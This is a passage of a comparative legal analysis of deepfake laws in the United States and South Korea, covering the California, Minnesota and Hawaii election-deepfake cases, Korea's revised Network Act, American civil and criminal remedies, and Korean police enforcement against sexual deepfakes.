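The leading American case began with a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice president and running for president. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted it on 26 July 2024. In the video, an AI imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

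Elon Musk shared the video on X without saying it was a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom of California replied that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports. On 17 September Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes. AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against people who posted deceptive election media, and AB 2655 imposed duties on large platforms.

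AB 2839 had some of the limits Justice Breyer recommended in *United States v. Alvarez*. It applied mainly in the 120 days before an election, and only to people who knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. The content also had to be reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in the result by falsely depicting such things as election officials or voting machines. Anyone who received the content could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only reposted it.

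Judge John Mendez issued a preliminary injunction against AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, a month before the presidential election. Mendez thought the law probably restricted too much speech and forced people to add messages they did not want to their own speech. California did not appeal the order. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and another content creator, Kelly Chang Rickert, joined the challenge, and the parties asked for a final ruling on the same facts.

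### The judgment of August 2025

Mendez ruled for the challengers on 29 August 2025. *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) identifies three kinds of discrimination in the law. The law was content-based because it singled out candidates, ballots and other election subjects, and because it distinguished true depictions from false ones. It discriminated by viewpoint because it banned fakes that damaged a candidate but not fakes that helped one. It discriminated by speaker because broadcasters, and candidates who made fakes of themselves, could avoid liability with a disclaimer that did not protect most other people.

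Mendez rejected California's comparison with defamation and fraud because AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm and covered harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects," which goes well beyond reputation. He also objected that any viewer could sue under AB 2839, whereas only the person injured by a statement can sue for defamation. He cited the Supreme Court's 2014 Driehaus decision on the danger of malicious complaints.

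Under strict scrutiny, California won the first half of the argument. Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections and that deepfakes threatened it, citing the fake Biden robocalls and research on voters' behaviour. The state lost on less restrictive means, of which the order describes several:

- suits for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement;
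- a law limited to demonstrable falsehoods about when, where or how to vote;
- a law under which only candidates who had suffered actual harm could sue;
- public education, and fact-checking by officials, platforms or other users.

California's expert argued that deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for corrections. The challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, in which users of X add corrections to posts, and to Grok, the platform's chatbot. Mendez did not find that these corrections would reach most viewers before an election. But the state had to prove that they would fail, and it had neither done so nor shown that it had explored other methods first. The ruling therefore rests more on the burden of proof than on strong evidence that fact-checking works. Some alternatives are also slow. A defamation suit may compensate a candidate but will rarely finish in time to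 inform voters.

The viewpoint ruling makes the law harder to redraft. A legislature could remove the discrimination by covering flattering fakes too, as South Korea does, but the law would then restrict even more speech and be harder to justify as the least restrictive means. Limiting the ban to the most damaging fakes would bring back the viewpoint objection. A ban on lies about voting procedures would avoid most of this problem because the date of an election favours no candidate.

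### Labels on satire

California argued that Kohls had no reason to fear AB 2839, because a parody does not pretend to be an authentic record. Mendez disagreed, because ordinary people had mistaken the challengers' videos for real ones and the state had earlier said that a voter might believe the Harris video. AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a label identifying it as manipulated for satire or parody, and the label had to be so large that it would often fill the screen.

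Mendez held that such a label must pass strict scrutiny and wrote that it "would kill the joke". When California offered to drop the label's size requirement, he replied that the law would still single out satire for labels while requiring none on serious fakes meant to deceive, which are arguably more harmful. This is a good objection to California's drafting but a weaker one to labels in general, since a small, uniform notice on all realistic synthetic advertisements would not single out satire.

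The law was also too vague. A fake video in which a candidate promises open borders might please that candidate's supporters and anger everyone else, so nobody can predict whether it would harm the candidate's prospects. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody. South Korea's ban avoids this uncertainty because it does not require anyone to predict a video's effect on votes.

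### Why the platform law fell under Section 230

AB 2655 would have required large platforms to block deceptive election content, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. X Corp. and the video platform Rumble challenged it, relying partly on Section 230, which stops states from treating platforms as the publishers of users' posts. Requiring a platform to remove a user's video, and punishing it for not doing so, treats the platform as the video's publisher.

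Mendez agreed at a hearing on 5 August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble. Because he ruled on the basis of Section 230, Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment. The same reasoning could not apply to AB 2839, because Section 230 does not shield people from liability for content they made themselves.

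Congress could amend Section 230 to permit laws like AB 2655, but it cannot overrule a judgment based on the First Amendment. After such an amendment, those laws would face the First Amendment claims that Mendez left open.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026. X's law firm, Cahill (2026), argues that AB 2655 interferes with the platform's editorial choices, and reports that outside groups filed eleven briefs supporting the challengers. Rumble and the other challengers also argue that the law violates the First Amendment, which would give the court a second reason to block it. The briefs concern AB 2655, and the judgment on AB 2839 still stands. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

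### Minnesota's criminal law

Minnesota passed a criminal ban in 2023. It applies to people who spread a deepfake without the depicted person's consent, intending to injure a candidate or influence an election, if they know or reasonably should know that it is fake. The deepfake must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. A first offence normally carries up to 90 days in jail, compared with a maximum of seven years in South Korea.

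The original ban covered the 90 days before an election. In 2024 the legislature extended it to periods before party nominating conventions and after the start of absentee voting. It also required candidates for state or local office who break the law to forfeit their nomination or office. Kohls's lawyers say this penalty appears to be unique, but South Korean politicians face a similar one.

Kohls also sued Minnesota, joined by Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to block the law while the case continues. *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the opinion at length. The judges held that Kohls could not sue because the video, once labelled as parody, was not a deepfake under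 the statute. Kohls had also argued that the law would discourage others from sharing the videos, but he offered no evidence, and people had shared the Harris parody more than 240,000 times.

The same label on the same video had opposite effects in two federal courts. In California, the label did not meet the statute's requirements, so Kohls risked enforcement and was able to challenge the law, and won. In Minnesota, the law did not cover Kohls because of the label, so Kohls lacked standing to challenge it.

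Franson could sue because a viewer might have taken the unlabelled version as real. But she had voted for the law and then waited sixteen months after it passed, and the judges held that this delay justified refusing a preliminary injunction. They did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

Minnesota had already lost part of its evidence. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the state submitted two expert declarations arguing that free speech could not sufficiently counteract deepfakes. One of them, by Professor Jeff Hancock, cited an article that did not exist, and the state admitted that his use of ChatGPT had produced the false references. The trial judge excluded the whole declaration. The false references do not show that Hancock was wrong about deepfakes, but the exclusion left Minnesota with less evidence on a point that California later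 failed to prove.

The Eighth Circuit has denied a rehearing, and the institute says the case is on hold for possible coordination with a separate suit by X Corp. In July 2025 the judge in that suit paused X's constitutional claims but let its Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). That December, Judge Laura Provinzino rejected the Section 230 claim without deciding the First Amendment one, MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported. The claim failed for lack of standing because X had not shown that the law could harm it, Weld (2025) explains in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*. X then amended its complaint. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Attorney General Keith Ellison has asked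 the court to dismiss the amended complaint, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution.

Minnesota has kept its law for more than three years without having to defend it fully on the merits, so it is still unclear whether the law will survive. The Eighth Circuit struck down the state's earlier law on political falsehoods in 2014.

### Hawaii and the other states

Hawaii's law covered only advertisements and exempted those with a disclaimer, but a video's disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as the largest other text. A video made from existing footage also had to cite its sources. The rules applied from February of each election year until the general election, and violations carried criminal and civil penalties.

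Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's election deepfake law on 30 January 2026, in a suit by The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident, Dawn O'Brien. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces the main reasoning. Park found that the law punished a speculative risk of harm and left speakers to guess what that risk was. Hawaii's own expert agreed that teaching media literacy would help voters recognise deepfakes, but objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. Park answered that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. Hawaii had also conceded that much of what the law restricted was already defamation, and it offered no evidence that defamation law was inadequate.

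Most state laws remain in force. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reported in August that 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect, not counting those judges had blocked in California and Hawaii. The Montana order, which protects one political committee and its treasurer, came a month later. Minnesota and Texas ban such deepfakes for a set period before elections, and Maryland bans them year-round. The other states require disclosure, and some, including Colorado and Utah, also require details such as who made the deepfake and when. Ballotpedia's *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (2026) counts 33 states that have enacted election deepfake laws, including some whose laws are no longer in effect. It finds that only four have bans that make no exception for labelled material.

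A disclosure law that covers only paid political advertising is easier to defend. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on election advertisements under a test less demanding than strict scrutiny. Mendez refused to extend that reasoning to satirists, who, unlike campaigns, are not telling voters who paid for a message. Requiring a short notice on a campaign's own synthetic advertisements would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge than Hawaii's rules, though it would do nothing about anonymous posts.

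### A labelled parody and a flattering candidate

Suppose a comedian posts a realistic AI video of a mayoral candidate 30 days before the vote. The video displays the word "parody" throughout and ends with a call to vote for someone else.

In South Korea the comedian has probably committed a crime. The video is realistic and AI-made, it falls within the 90 days, and its last line makes it campaigning. The comedian could argue that nobody would confuse a labelled parody with reality, which is close to the Eighth Circuit's reading of Minnesota's law. Korean officials reject that argument, and the structure of Article 82-8 supports them. Without the last line, the comedian could also argue that the video merely expressed an opinion.

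Under Minnesota's law the labelled video is not a deepfake, so the comedian is safe. But a rival candidate's supporter who cuts off the label and reposts the video could be guilty. In California the comedian would have a strong First Amendment defence based on Mendez's ruling. The order protects only the three challengers, though, so another comedian might still have to raise that defence if a viewer sued.

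In the second case, a candidate for mayor uses AI to make a video of herself speaking fluent Vietnamese to immigrant voters. She approves the video, and it contains only promises she has made. In South Korea, she may post it with a label 91 days before the election, but posting it a day later is a crime. If she wins, she could lose the office if convicted. If the video also falsely claimed that she held a degree in Vietnamese, Article 250(1) could apply at any time.

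Minnesota's law does not apply because the candidate consented. AB 2839 allowed candidates to make deepfakes of themselves if they added a disclaimer, and a video that only made her look good would have been unlikely to harm a candidate anyway. In many other states she would need a disclosure. The American laws are more lenient toward her mainly because they treat an election deepfake as something done to a candidate. But voters may still be misled about whether she speaks their language, and only the Korean ban addresses that.

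### The edited video of President Yoon

One Korean dispute over satire involved a video made without AI. In February 2024, weeks before the general election, the video of President Yoon spread on TikTok and other platforms. Its maker had rearranged words from a televised speech Yoon gave as a candidate in 2022 so that he appeared to confess to leading an incompetent and corrupt government. The maker presented it in the title as an imagined "confession of conscience", but copies circulated without that explanation.

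Police investigated the video as possible defamation and asked the Korea Communications Standards Commission to act. On 23 February the commission told platforms to block it. Officials and news reports had called it a deepfake, although its maker had used ordinary editing.

Article 82-8 was already in force, but it fits the video poorly. The article covers material made with "artificial intelligence technology, etc.", and the video consisted of rearranged clips of a real speech. A prosecutor could argue that "etc." includes such editing, but that was not what the Assembly was debating. Yoon was also not a candidate, so the prosecutor would have had to show that the video campaigned for or against someone who was. If the maker had cloned Yoon's voice to say the same words, the video would have met the technology requirement, though viewers would have seen much the same thing.

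California's definition does not require AI, so it would have covered the editing. If Yoon had been a candidate there, the maker could have relied on Mendez's reasoning about satire. South Korea's block did not require proof that anyone had broken the election law, and it came while people were still deciding how to vote.

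## False information outside sex and elections

A fake clip of a company director, a singer or a flood usually falls outside the laws on sexual and election deepfakes. In South Korea, the main laws against it are criminal defamation law and, since 7 July 2026, a revised Network Act with new damages and duties for platforms. The United States has no equivalent of the revised Act. Victims there use older laws on defamation, fraud, impersonation and the commercial use of a person's identity, each covering part of the problem.

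### Online defamation as a crime

Article 70 of the Network Act makes it a crime to damage someone's reputation online. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison if the statement is false and three years if it is true. Either way, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to slander the victim, which ordinary defamation by true statements does not require. Judges generally find no intent to slander when a statement mainly served the public interest. Prosecutors cannot pursue a case if the victim expressly objects.

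Article 70 easily covers a fake video of an actor confessing to a theft that never happened, because the video makes a false claim about the actor. A fake of the same actor praising a brand of noodles is just as false but damages nobody's reputation. According to *South Korean law targeting false online information takes effect* (2026), an AFP report published by BSS, prosecutors have indicted a right-wing YouTuber who allegedly used AI-generated audio to support a false story that the actor Kim Soo-hyun had been in a relationship with an actress, since dead, when she was under age. The scandal forced Kim to stop appearing in public, and a major project was postponed indefinitely. The indictment came before the revised Act took effect, so prosecutors did not need a new law to bring the case.

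Reformers hoped the revision would narrow the crime of defamation by true statements. Legislators discussed limiting it to facts about private life but left its scope unchanged, according to the law firm BKL's outline, *Korea Tightens Rules on False and Manipulated Information* (2025). Four Constitutional Court justices had wanted roughly the same limit in 2021. Legislators also raised the maximum fine for false statements from 50 million to 70 million won and provided for the recovery of profits from the crime.

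They did remove true statements from the Act's list of "illegal information", so victims can use the new rules on damages and reporting against defamatory falsehoods but not against true statements. A truthful post can still lead to a prison sentence, even though the new rules don't require the platform to handle a complaint about it.

### What the revised Act prohibits

The National Assembly passed the revision on 24 December 2025 by 170 votes to 3, with four abstentions. Many opposition members boycotted the vote, as DW's *South Korea's 'fake news' law tests press autonomy* (2026) reports. The Act defines false information as content that is wholly or partly untrue, and manipulated information as content altered so that people mistake it for fact. By BKL's account, distributing either kind online is unlawful when three conditions are met:

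- the person knows that the information is false or manipulated;
- the person intends to harm others or to obtain an unjust profit; and
- the information infringes someone's personal rights or property rights, or the public interest.

The prohibition does not cover satire and parody, and it applies whether or not the content was made with AI. Shin Young-kyun, a director general at the Broadcasting Media Communications Commission, said at a briefing on 8 July that AI-made content is covered only if it is false or manipulated (Lee, 2026, *Platforms Subject to the Misinformation Act*). A clearly labelled synthetic advertisement should therefore be lawful, whereas the election ban applies even to labelled content.

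This prohibition reuses the words "public interest", which the Constitutional Court found too vague for a criminal law in the Minerva case. But breaking the prohibition is not in itself a crime. The penalties depend on who posted the information and what happened afterwards.

| Rule | Type of law | Who is liable | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation by a false statement | Criminal | Anyone who means to slander the victim | 7 years, or a fine of 70 million won |
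| Defamation by a true statement | Criminal | Anyone who means to slander the victim | 3 years, or a fine of 30 million won |
| Ordinary damages | Civil | Anyone who causes harm on purpose or through negligence | The loss, or up to 50 million won if its amount is hard to prove |
| Enhanced damages | Civil | Large publishers that earn income from posting | Five times the loss |
| Surcharge | Administrative | Publishers with such income that repeat what a court has ruled unlawful | 1 billion won |

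Ordinary damages apply most broadly, because careless posters can owe them as well as dishonest ones. Enhanced damages apply only to people whose business is conveying facts or opinions to the public, which can include newspapers and individuals who run popular gaming channels. According to BKL's *Partial Amendment to the Enforcement Decree of the Network Act* (2026), the publisher must have posted at least three items in the previous three months and earned income from advertising, sponsorship or similar sources. The publisher must also have at least 100,000 subscribers or have averaged at least 100,000 monthly views over that period.

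The victim must then prove that the publisher knew the information was unlawful and meant to cause harm or gain an unfair advantage. That advantage can include political or social influence as well as money, according to Jung (2026) in *Korea's 'fake news' law set to redraw online speech rules*. If a court finds a loss of 40 million won, it can award up to 200 million won.

Publishers have two main defences. Information published in the public interest is exempt from enhanced damages, and the commission says that reports the publisher believed on reasonable grounds are also exempt. A publisher can also ask the court for an early ruling that the claimant is suing to obstruct legitimate criticism. If the court agrees and the claimant is a public figure, it orders publication of the dismissal. The decree's list of public figures includes election candidates, party leaders, senior officials,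 the heads of media companies and those who control large business groups, but not celebrities. People on the list can still sue, and being listed only exposes them to some embarrassment if a court finds that they abused the process.

The surcharge applies to anyone who earns money from posting, regardless of subscriber count, and who twice distributes information that a final court judgment has already found to be illegal or false and manipulated. Shin said the lowest tier starts at 5 million won. The commission decides whether a later post is the same information, for example when only the background has changed. This could matter a great deal for deepfakes, because anyone can generate a slightly different version in minutes.

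### What platforms have to do

The duties for platforms apply to services on which users share information with each other and which averaged at least one million daily users in the last three months of the previous year. Search and shopping services are exempt. The commission has designated nine companies: Naver, Kakao, Nate, DC Inside, AXZ (which runs the Daum portal), Google, Meta, X and TikTok.

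People who report a post must give their name, contact details, the post's location, their reasons and supporting material. The platform must confirm receipt. It may then delete or block the post, show it to fewer people, stop it from earning money, suspend the account or reject the complaint. If it acts, it must give reasons to both sides, who have six months to object and can then go to mediation and to court. Every six months, the platform must publish figures on reports and its responses. It must also have its own written policy for judging complaints, but Shin acknowledged that it faces no deadline for writing one and no penalty for not having one.

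Accounts differ on whether platforms must remove false information. The Asia Business Daily described deletion or blocking as mandatory, while BKL's outline lists them as measures a platform may take. The commission's briefing supports BKL's version, since Shin said the platform decides whether to act.

The rule is stricter for hate speech that incites violence or discrimination, another new category of illegal information. The commission can order a platform to remove it, and a platform that refuses without good reason can face criminal penalties (Jung, 2026, *Korea's 'fake news' law is in force*). A deepfake showing members of a minority committing a crime that never happened could fall under both sets of rules.

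The companies doubt that they can judge falsity. A source familiar with Kakao told Jung that the company cannot realistically investigate the motives behind each post. The legal definition, however, depends on what the poster knew and intended. Kakao and Naver plan to send hard cases to KISO, the industry's self-regulatory body. Because the Act could be read as covering email and private messages, KISO (2026) has issued a guideline that excludes them. Media commissioner Ryu Shin-hwan said open chat rooms may still be covered.

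Platforms can also ask outside fact-checkers for help. In July only one Korean organisation, the broadcaster JTBC, had the international certification that the commission planned to require, and neither Naver nor Kakao had shown interest in an agreement with it. Shin also said that platforms cannot promise to act on AI-made content that they cannot judge with current technology. This system may therefore handle convincing deepfakes worst.

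### What American victims can use

In the United States, victims of defamation normally have to sue. Some states still have criminal defamation laws, but prosecutors rarely use them. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Private individuals usually need to prove only negligence.

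The actual-malice rule gives little protection to someone who makes a deepfake, since the maker can hardly claim to have thought it was real. It mainly protects people who believed the clip and shared it. Section 230 protects those people even more, because it covers users as well as platforms. Courts have applied it to people who repost someone else's material, even when they know it is defamatory. So if nobody can identify the maker, the victim may have no one to sue.

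Wire fraud is the strongest criminal law in this area, with up to 20 years in prison, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution. Prosecutors must prove a scheme to obtain money or property by deception on a point that matters, using electronic communications that cross state lines. The scheme does not have to succeed, so someone who clones a finance director's voice and asks an employee for a transfer can be guilty even if the employee hangs up. But the law does not apply to a person who posts a fake only to humiliate the director, because that person is not trying to obtain money or property.

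Impersonation laws fill some of this gap. California makes it a misdemeanour to impersonate a real person online, convincingly and without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. In 2025 Pennsylvania created a crime of "digital forgery", which covers forged likenesses that someone passes off as genuine with intent to defraud or injure. The federal Take It Down Act uses the same term only for intimate images. The Federal Trade Commission has a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, and proposed in 2024 to extend it to individuals. These laws suit deepfakes better than defamation law does, because the wrong is the false identity and the victim need not prove damage to reputation. But an intent to "harm" or "injure" could cover much harsh political satire, so prosecutors who relied on it alone would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

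The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In the United States it is state law, and its scope varies. California's statute covers the use of someone's name, voice or likeness on products or in advertising, so the actor in the noodle advertisement would have a good claim there. South Korea's unfair competition law has included a similar civil rule for famous people since 2022. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extended protection to imitations of a person's voice and to some tools designed to make them. These laws offer little help against fakes that aren't used to sell anything.

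The NO FAKES Act would create a national right over digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or appearance. A bipartisan group in Congress reintroduced it in April 2025. It would let anyone, famous or not, sue people who knowingly made or published an unauthorised replica, and would require platforms to remove replicas after a notice. The bill has exceptions for news, documentary, commentary, satire and parody. It would count as intellectual property law, which Section 230 does not override, so platforms that ignored notices could be liable. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January.

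Almost none of these laws cover a fake video of a flood that shows no recognisable person. If its maker collects donations for the imaginary victims, that is wire fraud. A federal law punishes hoaxes about certain attacks, such as bombings, but not about natural disasters. Otherwise, *United States v. Alvarez* probably protects the video, even if people flee their homes because of it.

The Korean rules cover the flood video only slightly better. The revised Act prohibits knowingly spreading such a video for profit if it infringes the public interest, and a platform may remove it. But damages require a claimant who has suffered a loss, and the surcharge requires an earlier court judgment. Someone who only frightens the public may therefore break the prohibition without anyone being able to enforce it in court. If emergency services respond to the false alarm, prosecutors could try charging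 the older crime of obstructing public officials by deception.

### The fake executive

Suppose a YouTuber with 150,000 subscribers and advertising income posts a realistic AI video in which the chief executive of a battery maker admits to hiding a fire risk. The executive never said it and the batteries are safe, but customers cancel their orders.

In South Korea, the executive can go to the police, and the YouTuber faces up to seven years in prison for online defamation if prosecutors prove intent to slander. Spreading false facts to damage a company's credit or obstruct its business is also a crime under the Criminal Act. If the YouTuber had bet on the company's shares falling, the law on financial markets would apply too. The executive and the company can sue, and because the channel is large enough and earns money, they can ask for up to five times their losses. Google must acknowledge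 a report about the video but may leave it up. The commission cannot impose a surcharge unless the YouTuber posts the video twice more after losing in court.

In the United States, the executive would first sue for defamation. The chief executive of a well-known company may count as a public figure, who must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, but the YouTuber made the video and so knew it was false. If the executive wins, the award could be larger than in South Korea. Many states allow punitive damages for deliberate defamation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court suggested a rough constitutional limit of nine times the actual loss, compared with five times in South Korea. The YouTuber would probably not go to prison unless the video was part of a scheme to make money from investors or broke a state impersonation law.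 YouTube would not be legally required to respond to the executive's complaint, and followers who reposted the clip would be immune.

The two systems therefore differ more on imprisonment and platform regulation than on damages. South Korea's five-fold damages rule looks modest compared with American punitive damages, although it applies nationwide and to a class of speakers defined in advance.

The outcome changes if the executive really hid the fire risk and the YouTuber used AI to re-enact the confession. Korean prosecutors could then charge defamation by a true statement, although the public's interest in knowing about dangerous batteries should defeat the charge. The footage might still count as manipulated information if viewers took it for a real recording. In the United States, the defamation suit would usually fail because the video's main point was true, unless the invented confession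 made the executive look substantially worse than the facts did.

An anonymous poster would be hard to pursue in either country. The Korean mediation body can order a platform to hand over a user's details, and a platform that refuses without good reason can be fined up to 10 million won. But Shin said Koreans might need to go through American courts to get information from American companies, and those courts usually require some evidence that the claim is sound before they reveal a speaker's name.

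### Objections and replies

Journalists fear the damages most. The Journalists Association of Korea said that the prospect of repeated large claims could have an "unavoidable chilling effect", according to Kim's (2026) Associated Press report, *South Korean law targeting ‘fake news’ takes effect*. The association also called for safeguards for reporting in the public interest. Shin answered that the Act already has several. These do apply in the final judgment, but a reporter has to be sued before using any of them, and a politician or the head of a conglomerate can afford to lose the case. An early ruling shortens the case, but the reporter still needs a lawyer.

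The conservative People Power Party objects more to the platform rules. Its leaders wore black masks at a press conference the day before the Act took effect, and its spokesperson Cho Yong-sool predicted that platforms would "excessively remove information". More than 140,000 people signed a petition for repeal in a month. The Act also has progressive opponents, according to 심's article *Progressives also call disinformation law unconstitutional*.

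Ryu replied that these fears were exaggerated. He stressed that the state's content reviewers will not examine false or manipulated information and that platforms do not owe enhanced damages (Lee, 2026, *It's Not Online Pre-Censorship*). This answers the claim that officials will decide what is true, but it is a weaker answer to the claim about over-removal, since a platform that deletes a disputed post avoids an argument and faces no obvious penalty if the post was accurate. Although the courts decide what is false, the commission weighs "policy distortion" when it sets the size of a surcharge. Shin described this as one measure of a falsehood's social impact, but it invites the suspicion that lies about government policy will draw larger surcharges than other lies.

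American officials have also objected. Soon after the Assembly passed the bill, Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, wrote on X that it was ostensibly about defamatory deepfakes but went much further and endangered cooperation on technology. She preferred giving victims civil remedies to giving regulators power over viewpoints. This criticism fits the hate-speech orders better than the rules on false information, which rely mainly on civil suits. CCIA, an American industry group, had already complained in *Proposed Amendments to Korea’s Network Act to Control Content* (2025) that the proposal would make companies police "vaguely defined" information. According to The Asia Business Daily, the Assembly's deliberations had included warnings about punitive damages and trade friction with the United States.

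On 6 August 2026 four Republican members of the House of Representatives, led by Jim Jordan, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, wrote to the Korean commission and asked for a briefing by 20 August. Their letter, from the House Judiciary Committee (2026), speaks for members of Congress, not for the administration. Some of its main points are wrong or overstated:

- **Definition.** The members wrote that the Act does not define false information. It does, although "wholly or partly untrue" is so broad that most of the work falls to the tests of knowledge and intent.
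- **Fines.** They wrote that the commission can fine users it "deems" to have spread such information. A court must first have ruled against that information in a final judgment.
- **American targets.** They wrote that the vast majority of platforms covered are American. Of the nine companies designated in July, five are Korean and three are American, the other being TikTok.

The members were right that the commission offered no grace period, as Financial News' *KMCC to Enforce 'False Information Law' Without Grace Period* (2026) confirms. They also had reason to worry about Americans' posts, because a platform that removes an American's post worldwide after a Korean complaint would be removing speech that the First Amendment may protect. Mediation in Seoul would be of little practical use to the person who wrote it.

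The Constitutional Court has not yet decided whether the revised Act is constitutional. The newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that a panel dismissed a complaint by a lawyer, Gong Won-jun, on 21 July because it did not meet the filing requirements. Gong had challenged an item on the list of illegal information, not the definition of false and manipulated information. People who complain directly about a statute must normally show that it already affects their own rights. A publisher that loses a suit for enhanced damages could show this more easily than a lawyer complaining two weeks after the Act took effect.

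## What enforcement has achieved

South Korean police have identified thousands of people suspected of making, sharing or keeping sexual deepfakes, but far fewer who broke the election ban. In the United States, publishing sexual deepfakes became a federal crime only in May 2025, and the best-known prosecution over an election deepfake ended in an acquittal. It is harder to tell how much harm enforcement has prevented. Korean police recorded about a quarter fewer sexual deepfake cases in 2026 than in 2025, but the country's content regulator received more of the material.

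### The Korean police record on sexual deepfakes

During a crackdown on online sex crimes from November 2024 to October 2025, Korean police received reports of 4,413 offences and solved 77 percent of them, up from 70 percent a year earlier, according to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025). Police identified and booked 3,557 suspects, but took only 221 of them into custody. Newspapers translate the Korean word for being identified and booked as "arrested".

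Sexual deepfakes were the largest category, with 1,553 cases. That figure excludes many deepfakes of children, which police file under child exploitation material. Including those, there were 1,827 deepfake cases involving 1,438 suspects, and police solved 1,462 of the cases.

The Korea Herald reported that 895 of the deepfake suspects, about 62 percent, were teenagers. Teenagers also made up about half of the suspects in online sex crimes as a whole. Jung (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, counts 1,761 teenagers among 3,557 suspects and gives their share as 47.6 percent, but those counts yield 49.5 percent. The lower percentage fits a total of about 3,700, so police may have counted some people more than once. Moon (2025), in *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*, describes a 15-year-old who ran deepfake pornography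 channels on Telegram and says the case was not unusual.

A second crackdown ran from 17 November 2025 to 31 October 2026. Police arrested 3,430 people and detained 148, according to 김 (2026), in *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*. Sexual deepfake cases fell to 1,168, fewer than those involving child exploitation material, and teenagers made up 59 percent of the deepfake suspects.

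Police also pursued customers. A man in his twenties advertised on social media that he would turn photographs of customers' acquaintances into sexual videos, which he sold from 2023 until February 2026. Police arrested him and 112 buyers, all men, who had sent him pictures of their victims. Buying a sexual deepfake became a crime in October 2024, so prosecutors have a simple charge for any purchase after that date.

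Undercover work grew faster than any other method. Police opened 879 undercover investigations during the second crackdown, more than three times as many as the year before, and arrested 877 people through them. Until June 2025, police could go undercover only when the victims were minors. Extending this power to cases with adult victims matters because a closed chat group may have no members who want to report it.

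Jung (2026) describes one such investigation in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*. In December 2025, a court allowed Busan police to enter a Telegram room under a false identity. After several months, the investigator identified one suspected distributor as a traffic officer at a Seoul police station. The search warrant listed three deepfake images, but the officer turned out to have about 2,600, along with some 3,000 other illegal images and videos. Police allege that between March 2022 and July 2026 he made more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew, and he has reportedly confessed.

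### From suspect to sentence

Arrest totals are a poor measure of punishment. Police refer cases to prosecutors, who may bring charges, drop the case or send a young suspect to a juvenile court. The police announcements do not cover these later stages, so they cannot be used to calculate a conviction rate or an average sentence.

Age explains much of the gap between the penalties in the statute and what suspects face. Korean law does not allow criminal punishment of children under 14, but a juvenile court can order measures ranging from supervision by a guardian to two years in a juvenile institution. Of the 963 people police arrested over deepfakes between 28 August 2024 and 31 March 2025, 669 were teenagers, and 72 of those were too young to prosecute, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*.

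In a July 2026 case, the age limit led police to treat members of a group of friends differently. The eight boys, who attended a middle school in southern Gyeonggi Province, had made and shared sexual deepfakes of ten girls at their school. Police referred the four who were 14 or older to prosecutors and sent the other four to juvenile court, according to 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026).

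Prosecutors can also send older teenagers to juvenile court, and the sentencing guidelines for digital sex crimes, in force since 2021, apply only to defendants aged 19 or over. The seven-year maximum that legislators adopted in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what happens to most people the police catch.

Adults can receive very different treatment too. The Seoul traffic officer had come under investigation for a similar offence before he joined the police, but prosecutors suspended the indictment, meaning they chose not to put him on trial. In the Seoul National University case, two graduates and others made and spread fake sexual images of women they knew. A Seoul court sentenced the main defendant to ten years in prison, which an appeal court reduced to nine. Baek and Park place this case at the start of the 2024 wave, so the crimes came before the amendment. Even without it, judges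 could impose long sentences on adults who had many victims and faced several charges.

### The Korean record on election deepfakes

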